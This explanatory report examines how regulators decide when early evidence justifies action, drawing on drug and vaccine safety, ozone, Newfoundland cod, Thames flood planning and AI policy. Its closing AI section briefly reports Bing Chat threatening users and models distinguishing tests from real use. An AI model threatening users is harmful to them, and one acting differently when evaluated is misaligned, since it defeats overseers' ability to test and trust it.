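Congress responded to Vioxx with a 2007 law that required the FDA to build a safety monitoring system covering at least 100 million patients. In that system, called Sentinel, insurers and hospitals keep their own records, run a program that the FDA sends them and return only totals. Because the records show how many patients take a drug as well as how many are harmed, they can help correct voluntary reports. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. A check of records in the pilot system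 found that new users bled no more often than new users of the older drug warfarin, and FDA officials attributed the reports largely to stimulated reporting, in which attention to a drug leads people to report more of its side effects. But the check made little allowance for differences between the two groups of patients. A larger FDA study in 2014 found that older patients on dabigatran had fewer strokes and brain bleeds but more bleeding in the stomach and bowel, so the early reports had been partly right.

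A standing system also saves the time it takes to set up a study. The FDA first funded Graham's study of Vioxx in August 2001, and he presented results three years later. His supervisors thought the results "too preliminary", according to California Healthline's *FDA Officials Delayed, Discounted Study on Safety Risks of Vioxx*. He handed in a draft report on 30 September 2004, the day Merck withdrew the drug.

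Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested whether routine analysis of British general practice records would have detected the risk sooner. One design compared 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not, and it showed a significant risk once the drug had been on the market for three years. Another design compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the event with their own earlier use, and it gave a signal after two years, in 2001.

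The two-year result is less reliable than it looks. Vioxx was new and its sales were growing, so patients were more likely to be taking it in later periods than in earlier ones, whether or not it harmed them. That may be why the design gave a relative risk of 3.94 at two years and 1.83 over the full period, against 1.18 in the comparison between patients. The VIGOR trial had already produced warning signs in 2000, so records could have helped most by resolving the argument about naproxen a year or more before the label changed.

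Cruder figures rose even sooner. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports that hospital stays for heart attack rose sharply within eight months of the launch of Vioxx, and by 18.5 per cent while it was on sale. But cardiologists also adopted a broader definition of a heart attack in 2000, which would have raised the count even without Vioxx.

### RotaShield, 1999

In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it, compared with one of about 4,600 unvaccinated infants. The difference could easily have been chance, but the vaccine's label mentioned the condition and officials knew to watch for it.

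By early July 1999 the national vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, 12 of them in infants who had fallen ill within a week of a dose. On 16 July the CDC recommended that doctors suspend use of the vaccine. The count alone did not justify this, because about 15 cases would occur by chance in the week after a dose. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and roughly 51 in 100,000 infants develop the condition each year anyway, so the expected number was 1,500,000 × (1/52) × 0.00051.

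Officials acted because they knew that doctors report only a fraction of cases, so 12 reports probably meant many more than 15 cases. Most of the infants had also fallen ill after their first dose, and early figures from medical records in California and Minnesota also suggested a link with the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999. A study of 429 infants with the condition and 1,763 without it, published in 2001, confirmed the link. It found that the risk was about 22 times normal in the 3 to 14 days after the first dose, with an estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. Officials might have waited two years for this study, but they suspended the vaccine within 11 months of licensing.

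Withdrawing the rotavirus vaccine was a good decision in the United States, where the disease killed only a few dozen children a year. In poor countries it killed about one child in 300 before the age of five. If the vaccine had prevented only half of those deaths, it would have saved about 1,700 lives per million children and caused 100 to 200 cases of intussusception, a bowel condition that surgeons can usually treat but that often kills where there are no surgeons. Even if every case had been fatal, the vaccine would have saved far more children than it killed. But health ministries did not want a vaccine that Americans had rejected, and its successors did not reach the market until the mid-2000s, after trials of more than 60,000 infants each. Those vaccines also cause intussusception, though less often, and regulators accept the risk.

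### The Johnson & Johnson pause, 2021

On 13 April 2021 the CDC and FDA recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, and six women aged 18 to 48 had developed blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. One had died. The six cases amounted to fewer than one per million doses, but the combination is so rare that even a few cases stood out. European regulators had just linked the similar AstraZeneca vaccine to the same syndrome, which made coincidence less likely. Doctors also needed to know quickly, because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, might make this kind worse.

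The pause lasted ten days. By 23 April the agencies had found 15 clotting cases, all in women, among about 8 million doses, and they let vaccination resume with a warning. They estimated that a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would prevent six deaths from COVID-19 and cause seven clotting cases. A million doses given to women over 50 would prevent 394 deaths and cause one case. The pause therefore kept a useful vaccine from older people, and pausing only for younger women might have been enough. But officials did not yet know whether doctors had missed cases in men and older women, and two other vaccines were available.

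By the end of August 2021 the count had reached 54 cases and eight deaths among 14.1 million doses. That was 3.8 cases per million doses, about four times the rate in the first announcement. In May 2022 the FDA limited the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another.

The pause's effect on the wider vaccination campaign is harder to judge. In a poll later that April by the health research organisation KFF, 46 per cent of adults were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, compared with 69 per cent for each of its two rivals, and about one in five unvaccinated adults said the news had changed their mind about vaccination. Daily vaccinations in the United States peaked at about 3.4 million that same week and then fell. The pause cannot have caused much of the fall directly, because Johnson & Johnson had supplied fewer than one dose in 20. It may have discouraged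 people from taking the other vaccines, but supply was also overtaking demand by then because most people eager to be vaccinated already had been. The fall in confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine is clearer, and the risk that later emerged justified part of it.

The harm from both vaccines was easy to notice because it was a rare condition that appeared within days of an injection. The harm from Vioxx was harder to notice because the drug raised the rate of heart attacks, one of the most common causes of death, months after patients began taking it. The number of reports that should trigger action therefore depends on how unusual the illness is, and six cases of an extremely rare syndrome can be stronger evidence than thousands of heart attacks.

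### Surrogate endpoints as leading indicators

Regulators also need early signs of benefit. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that stands in for how long patients live and how well they feel. It is a leading indicator, and using it can save years. *Getting It Right*, a 2006 article on clinical trials, describes the pressure to use such measures in trials of chronic disease, which otherwise need many patients and long follow-up.

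In the 1980s cardiologists trusted one such indicator, frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Survivors who had them were more likely to die suddenly, and the FDA had approved drugs that suppressed them. Many doctors assumed that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. It gave two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, only to patients whose extra beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. The researchers had stopped this part of the trial in April 1989.

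The extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair the damage. The drugs also slowed the electrical signals in the heart muscle, which in damaged hearts can set off a fatal rhythm. An indicator can therefore predict harm well and still be a bad target for treatment. Extra heartbeats would have been a reasonable trigger for closer monitoring, because a trigger only has to predict the harm. With a surrogate endpoint, changing the indicator must also change the outcome.

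The FDA nevertheless created a formal route for surrogate endpoints in 1992, under pressure from people with AIDS who could not wait for conventional trials. Under accelerated approval, a drug for a serious disease can go on sale if it improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company must then confirm the benefit in further trials. This worked well for HIV. The FDA approved drugs based on immune cell counts and, later, the amount of virus in the blood, and US deaths from the disease fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997 as more patients took those drugs in combination.

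The weak point of accelerated approval has been confirming that the drugs work. A 2022 review by the health department's inspector general counted 278 accelerated approvals since 1992, of which 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of those, at least one trial was past its original completion date, in one case by almost 12 years. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to hurry, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for only 20 of 46 cancer uses that the FDA approved this way from 2013 to 2017.

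The drug Makena shows how long a mistaken approval can last. The FDA approved it in February 2011 to prevent premature birth, because women who took it in an earlier trial had fewer births before 37 weeks. In the confirmatory trial of 1,708 women, published in 2019, 11.0 per cent of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, against 11.5 per cent of those on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, the company contested it, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

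Congress tightened the rules on accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants this approval, and companies must report on the trial's progress every six months. The agency also has a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug whose trial fails or stalls. Approval does not expire automatically if the trial runs late, so officials must still decide to act.

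## What do environmental cases show about acting early or late?

Environmental damage can build up for decades before anyone can measure it, and some of it continues long after governments remove the cause. The United States restricted ozone-destroying chemicals before anyone had detected ozone loss, and an international treaty later tightened the limits in steps. Canada kept its main cod fishery open until the stock had collapsed, partly because some of the figures still looked healthy. The planners of London's flood defences try to avoid deciding too late by counting back from the year when the defences will no longer be good enough.

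### Ozone: a ban based on a hypothesis

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would destroy it. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then removes ozone (O₃) in two steps:

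Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom to attack again, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States restricted CFCs before anyone had observed any loss of ozone. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFC emissions at the 1976 rate would eventually remove about 7 per cent of the ozone layer, with a range of 2 to 20 per cent. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most spray cans, which had accounted for about half of the country's CFC use. The ban cost little because manufacturers could switch to pumps or other gases such as butane, and it exempted essential uses such as some medical sprays. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans.

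World production of CFCs fell for a few years but rose again in the 1980s as firms used more of them in foam, air conditioning and electronics cleaning. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on these uses but never adopted them. The Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose to about 16 per cent in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984, as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. A trigger set at a forecast loss of 10 per cent would have fired in 1979 and switched off in 1982, three years before scientists reported a severe loss over Antarctica.

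### Why the satellite did not raise the alarm first

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published that report in *Nature* in May 1985. Their station at Halley Bay had measured ozone since 1957. The average for October, early in the southern spring, had fallen by about a third, from around 300 units to around 200. Farman at first suspected that the ageing instrument was faulty, so he sent a replacement and waited for more readings before publishing.

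An American satellite, Nimbus 7, had been measuring ozone over nearly the whole planet since late 1978. Its software flagged readings below 180 units as probable errors, because nobody had ever recorded such low values, but it kept them, contrary to a popular story that it threw them away. In 1984 the NASA scientists who processed the data noticed a cluster of flagged readings over Antarctica from October 1983. They compared these with readings from a ground station at the South Pole, which were about 300 units. Two of the scientists, Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, later explained that the station's figures were wrong, but the disagreement made the team cautious. They planned to present their findings at a conference in August 1985, but Farman's paper came out first.

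The satellite data then showed that the thinning covered the whole continent. This was unexpected because existing models predicted a loss of a few per cent worldwide, mostly about 40 kilometres up. The Antarctic loss was much lower down, where ice clouds speed up the chlorine chemistry. A check that rejects implausible readings prevents a lot of wasted work, but it also delays the discovery of anything unprecedented. The NASA team noticed the problem only because somebody looked at how many readings the check had flagged and where they came from.

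### A modest first step with scheduled reviews

In March 1985, two months before Farman's paper, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research on the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and to halve it by the end of the 1990s. Scientists still disputed the cause of the Antarctic ozone loss at the time, and some blamed winds or the solar cycle. Two weeks after the signing, researchers who had flown instruments into the ozone hole announced that ozone was lowest where chlorine compounds were most abundant.

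The agreed cut was far too small to solve the problem. CFC-12, one of the two main CFCs, stays in the air for about a century, so natural processes remove only about 1 per cent of it a year. In the mid-1980s, emissions were adding about 5 per cent a year to the total in the air. If emissions had been halved, the total would still have grown by about 1.5 per cent a year, and holding it steady would have required a cut of about 80 per cent. Nobody can retrieve the gas once it has escaped, and that kind of irreversibility justifies acting on weaker evidence.

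The treaty made its limits easy to tighten. Governments had to review them in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene expert panels a year before each review to assess the science, the effects and the available substitutes. A two-thirds majority of members, representing at least half of consumption, could then tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covered. The change would bind every member without a new round of ratification.

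New evidence arrived before the first review. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, reported that ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 per cent from 1969 to 1986 over the northern hemisphere's middle latitudes, where most people in Europe and North America live. These figures allowed for natural cycles. The panel relied on ground stations because part of the satellite's instrument had darkened in orbit and exaggerated the global loss. Within ten days the American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs, even though its chief executive had told senators earlier that month that the science did not justify deep cuts.

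At the 1990 review in London, governments agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, after a new assessment found ozone losses in spring and summer as well as winter, they moved the date to 1996. In a simulation published in 2009, NASA scientists estimated that two thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065 if CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year.

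### How much of the ozone success was luck?

Several circumstances made CFCs easier to control than most pollutants. A few chemical companies made nearly all of them, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could hope to sell the replacements. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, comes from almost every business and household.

In 1987, substitutes for CFCs were expected but not ready for sale. Chemical companies had looked for them in the late 1970s and largely stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 DuPont said it could develop them in about five years if regulation created a market. The prospect of rules therefore helped produce the substitutes that made the rules affordable, and a government that waited for substitutes before regulating might have waited much longer. Poorer countries still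 needed help paying for the change, and China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after the London meeting set up a fund for it.

It was also lucky that industry had used CFCs, which contain chlorine, rather than bromine compounds. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He argued that if industry had used bromine compounds instead, an ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before scientists knew what to look for.

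In 2018 scientists monitoring the treaty's effects reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards. Independent measurements like these matter when the people who report a figure have a reason to falsify it, as some officials have done with air-quality readings.

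### Newfoundland cod: a misleading measure of abundance

In the late 1960s, fishing fleets, most of them foreign, took up to 800,000 tonnes of cod a year off Newfoundland and Labrador. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977. It aimed to catch about a fifth of the fishable stock each year, so the catch limit depended on its scientists' estimate of that stock.

Because scientists cannot count cod directly, they estimate the size of each year's brood by adding up the catches from it. This sum is nearly complete for a brood that has almost died out, but most four-year-old cod are still in the sea, so estimating their number requires other evidence. For this stock, scientists used research surveys, in which ships trawl at randomly chosen places, and the catch per hour of commercial trawlers. The estimate of the current stock, on which next year's catch limit depends, is therefore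 the least reliable, and only several more years of catches can correct it.

Commercial catch rates stayed high because trawler crews do not fish at random. They find dense shoals with sonar, and as cod became scarcer the remaining fish gathered in a smaller area. If C is the catch per hour and N the number of fish, a common way to describe this is

C = q × N^β

where q measures how efficient the boats and gear are, and β is less than 1. With β at 1, the catch rate would fall in proportion to the stock. Suppose instead that β is 0.5 and that better equipment raises q by 5 per cent a year. If the stock falls by 60 per cent over ten years, the effect of fewer fish is to multiply the catch rate by 0.63, and the effect of better equipment is to multiply it by 1.63. The result is 1.03, so the trawlers' records would show no decline at all.

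Inshore fishermen set their traps and nets in fixed places, so they could not follow the fish. They later told researchers that between 1980 and 1991 their catch rates had fallen by 40 per cent in traps and 75 per cent in gillnets. Many had complained in the 1980s, but officials could blame cold water for keeping the cod offshore.

In the spring of 1987, government scientists calculated that Canada's target would allow a cod catch of 266,000 tonnes in 1988. Baird, Bishop and Murphy recount that by the autumn of 1988 it was clear the scientists had overestimated the stock. A new assessment in early 1989 cut the figure for 1989 to about 125,000 tonnes. Because the government feared for jobs in the fishing towns, it set the limit at 235,000 tonnes, nearly twice the advice. It lowered the limit slowly over the next two years and closed the fishery in July 1992, putting about 30,000 people out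 of work. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*, which blames political and bureaucratic interference in government science, reports that the mass of spawning cod fell nearly a hundredfold.

Over-reliance on trawlers' catch rates does not fully explain the collapse of northern cod. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, treats this explanation as a hypothesis to test, because researchers had not checked every supposed lesson of the collapse against the data. In 1986 scientists estimated how heavily boats were fishing, once using the catch rates and once using the research survey, and got similar results. But that November an internal paper argued that the catch rates were biased and that scientists had overestimated the stock for years. Cod numbers in the offshore surveys kept falling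 after the fishery closed, so some scientists think that cold water or other natural causes played a large part.

### Harvest control rules

A harvest control rule is a policy trigger for fisheries. Managers agree in advance what share of a stock boats may catch at each level of abundance, so if an assessment finds fewer fish, the permitted catch falls without a new debate. Most rules have an upper reference point, below which the permitted share starts to fall, and a lower one at which fishing stops. The table shows an invented rule with reference points at 500,000 and 200,000 tonnes and a normal share of 20 per cent.

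| Estimated stock (tonnes) | Share boats may catch | Catch limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 20% | 120,000 |
| 400,000 | 13.3% | 53,000 |
| 300,000 | 6.7% | 20,000 |
| 200,000 or less | 0 | 0 |

When the estimate falls by a third, from 600,000 to 400,000 tonnes, the limit falls by more than half. A rule like this would have bound the Canadian government in 1989, but it would not have corrected the earlier assessments. If the true stock is 300,000 tonnes and scientists estimate 600,000, the rule allows boats to catch 120,000 tonnes, which is 40 per cent of the fish and six times what it would allow if the estimate were correct. Managers therefore test proposed rules in simulations that include such errors, and choose one that still protects the stock when the estimate is wrong.

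Norway and Russia adopted a harvest control rule for Barents Sea cod in 2002. The spawning stock rose to record levels within about ten years, helped by warmer water and less illegal fishing, and the catch limit reached 1 million tonnes in 2013. Fewer young fish have survived since then, and the two governments cut the limit from 885,600 tonnes in 2021 to 285,000 in 2026. Canadian ministers had refused to cut a limit that fast in 1989. But a cap on yearly changes to the limit slowed the Barents Sea cuts, and the stock was still shrinking as they took effect.

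Comparisons across many fisheries also favour managed stocks. Hilborn and colleagues (2020), in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, found that regions with less developed management had three times the fishing pressure and half the abundance of stocks that scientists regularly assess. But well-managed fisheries also tend to be in places with richer governments, better data and stronger enforcement, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rule. Rules have failed because of bad estimates in the United States too. In 2008 scientists thought that cod in the Gulf of Maine were recovering, but a 2011 assessment put the stock at only about a fifth of its target.

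Reference points can also change. In 2023 Canadian scientists recalculated the lower reference point for northern cod using a longer run of data, and concluded that the stock had been above it since 2016. Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024. The stock's status changed more because of the new calculation than because of a sudden increase in fish.

### How often do precautionary rules turn out to be mistaken?

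Ozone and cod are among the cases in the European Environment Agency's 2001 report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. According to its *Twelve late lessons* chapter, the editors wanted to know when the first credible scientific warning about each hazard came and what regulators then did. The gap between warning and action was often very long. For example, a British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. But all 14 case studies concerned warnings that governments had ignored or acted on late, so the report could not show how often a warning turns out to be wrong. The editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

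Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's second volume. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms, mostly from a few books and articles critical of regulation. They counted a case as genuine only if regulators had taken an official measure against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. The phrase comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which used it to mean a probability of 67 to 95 per cent.

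Only four of the 88 cases turned out to be false alarms on which regulators had acted. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize for fear of a crop disease that did not return. In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu, and in 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin. The fourth case was US regulators' long reluctance to let food producers kill germs with radiation. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for example, but a US government programme found that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests. For about another third, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. The rest were mostly alarms on which no regulator acted, or cases where critics had looked at only part of the risk.

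The swine flu case shows that acting on what turns out to be a false alarm can still be reasonable. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey had fallen ill with a virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one had died. The vaccination programme's budget was $135 million, while the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination prevented the whole loss, the cost-loss rule would justify it once the probability of a pandemic reached 2 to 3.5 per cent, or about 4 to 7 per cent if it prevented half. This calculation leaves out harm from the vaccine, which turned out to cause a rare form of paralysis in about one extra person per 100,000. About 40 million people had received it before the programme stopped. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Other officials thought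 that distributing it would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea.

Critics object to how the review sorted its cases. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) responds to an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox welcomed the attempt to measure the problem but argued that the study's criteria were questionable and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. An article published by the Cambridge Network argues that "high confidence" is a subjective judgement and that the definition of a false positive leaves out scares on which regulators did not act. One example is the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Vaccination rates fell in Britain, but the case does not count because no health agency restricted the vaccine.

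If every uncertain case were a false alarm, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33 of the 88 cases, or from 5 to 38 per cent. Mobile phones were one of the uncertain cases. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization concluded that they probably do not cause brain cancer, so that case now looks more like a false alarm than it did at the time of the study.

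Neither percentage is the rate at which precautionary rules fail, because Hansen and Tickner started from a list of alleged mistakes, not a sample of all precautionary rules. Their result is better evidence against the critics' lists, which should have contained the strongest examples but mostly did not. They also conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their evidence does not support this for rules in general. The Late Lessons case studies have the opposite bias because the editors chose hazards that had done harm, much as GAO's evidence on bank triggers came mainly from banks that had failed.

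### The Thames Estuary: triggers that allow for building time

Flood defences take so long to build that a trigger based on actual flooding would come decades too late. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, therefore uses adaptive pathways in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, first published in 2012. The plan lists several possible sequences of works, and the agency uses monitoring to decide when to start the next step and whether to switch sequences. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years, officials check ten indicators every five years, including sea level, river flows and the condition of the flood walls, and revise the whole plan every ten years.

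One of the indicators is how often operators close the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London. They shut it when they forecast a tide high enough to spill over the walls upstream. As the sea rises, more tides will reach that height, and each closure takes time away from maintenance and holds up ships. The Agency has therefore set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Raising the walls upstream lets higher tides pass safely, so the barrier needs to close less often.

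The yearly count varies widely. From 1982 to 2020 it was above ten in only three years, with 24 closures in 2000–01, 20 in 2002–03 and 50 in 2013–14. Operators made most of those 50 closures to keep the tide out so that a river swollen by rain could drain, not because of high seas. A trigger set at 50 closures a year would have given a false alarm in 2014. In 2021 the Agency still found no statistically significant increase.

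The Environment Agency moved its deadlines because it expected Thames Barrier closures to increase faster as sea-level rise accelerates. The sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by an average of about 1.4 millimetres a year from 1911 to 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990 to 2018. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, by Brand and Haigh, describes a model that simulates many combinations of tides, storms, river flows and forecasting errors to estimate the average number of closures in each future year. Based on the model's results, the Agency brought forward the first raising of the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050.

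A lead-time threshold is the level at which a defence fails, minus the change expected while its replacement is planned and built. If a new barrier takes 30 years and the sea keeps rising by 3.6 millimetres a year, the sea will rise by about 11 centimetres in that time, so officials must decide while it is still 11 centimetres below the level at which the existing defence fails. The Agency plans for a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, an average of about 10.5 millimetres a year. At that rate, the margin must be about 31 centimetres.

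The Environment Agency expects the Thames Barrier to stop giving enough protection against storm tides in 2070. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that officials moved the deadline for choosing a replacement or upgrade from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. They also reconsidered the options because the costs and benefits had become much closer than in 2012. Planners must secure land for all the options until they choose one, according to the agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. When projections change, the required wall heights stay the same and only the dates for reaching them move.

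| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's replacement or upgrade | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have it working | 2070 | 2070 |

Even the new dates may be too late. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior Agency officials had told ministers that London may need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060, because the gates are closing more often than expected and wearing out faster. They expected closures to reach 50 a year by 2035 (Rosanes, *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*), and some doubted that the Agency could get enough riverside landowners to cooperate in raising the upstream walls. A new barrier could cost at least £20 billion and take up to 30 years to build (The Greenwich Wire, 2026). The existing one opened in the early 1980s, about 30 years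 after the 1953 flood that prompted it. If a new one does take 30 years, the government would have to decide by 2030 to have it ready in 2060, and has already missed the 2020 deadline for having it ready in 2050.

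## How much evidence should AI rules require?

The United States restricted CFCs because two chemists had predicted damage that nobody had yet measured. Governments now have to decide whether predictions about AI also justify rules. Almost everyone in the debate wants policy based on evidence, but they disagree about what counts as evidence and what a government may do before it has any.

### The evidence dilemma

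*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), written by 96 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, named the problem the evidence dilemma. Measures based on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if a government waits for strong evidence, a sudden leap in AI capabilities could leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to limit. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that early rules can become entrenched even when they don't work. Neither edition recommends a policy.

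The evidence in the first edition began to go out of date before it was published. The experts finished writing on 5 December 2024. Before the edition came out in January, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done well on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note telling readers that AI had gained capabilities since the experts assessed the risks, and that nobody yet had evidence of o3's effects in the real world.

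The dilemma is worse for risks that depend on future capabilities. For these, Bengio and colleagues rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory, whereas they find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, such as scams and fake intimate images.

### The case for waiting

Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Every new computer system is already subject to laws developed over decades, and fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot. Casado warns that rules aimed at imagined dangers waste effort, hold back useful technology and can be captured by the firms they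 regulate.

He also points to past false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 language model was too dangerous to release, but companies have sold far more powerful models for years with, in his view, minimal effects on security. Many also feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but he found no meaningful example. The firm, a16z, later argued on the podcast page *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* that agencies should have the resources to enforce existing law, and that any new law should define the marginal risk and target the harm directly.

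Others with no stake in AI companies have made similar arguments. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans. He said regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against.

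The false alarms Casado cites show that some predictions were wrong, but they are weak evidence about later models. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-linked attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. The researchers could not tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

### The case for rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof favours inaction, because evidence can be missing for reasons unrelated to the size of a risk. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory. Others have no precedent, as when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after nine successful missions. Companies also choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing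 a report on the cause.

Casper and colleagues also note that AI companies employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI, and that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. These comparisons are open to the same objection as the European Environment Agency's case studies, because both industries turned out to be wrong, and a company with money at stake can still be right about a risk.

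Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits food companies. Process rules govern how developers work, as nutrition labelling requirements do for food companies. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, and the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one, a government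 institute to study AI.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested around the time of his veto, makes similar recommendations. It favours public disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harms. Its lead writers describe these measures as ways to generate evidence for later policy. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

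Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors had proposed a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a specific model capability, to policy responses. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that this closely resembles an if-then commitment, a promise to have specific safeguards in place if a model shows a given capability. People who disagree about whether or when a capability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Norway and Russia likewise agreed on a catch rule for cod without having to agree on how many cod there would be.

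### Evidence for a harm that has not happened

Rules against the worst harms aim to stop them from ever happening, so direct evidence of them should never exist. Newsom himself wrote in his veto message that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Bommasani and colleagues therefore count modelling, simulation, historical cases and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as evidence alongside observed harm.

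The ozone case supports them up to a point. Chemists were right about how CFCs destroy ozone, but their forecasts of the eventual loss kept changing. Indirect evidence about AI is weaker still, because researchers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output. Tests can exaggerate dangers, since behaviour that researchers provoke in a laboratory may not occur elsewhere. Tests can also miss dangers, partly because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, models trained to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, including giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as other models on standard benchmarks.

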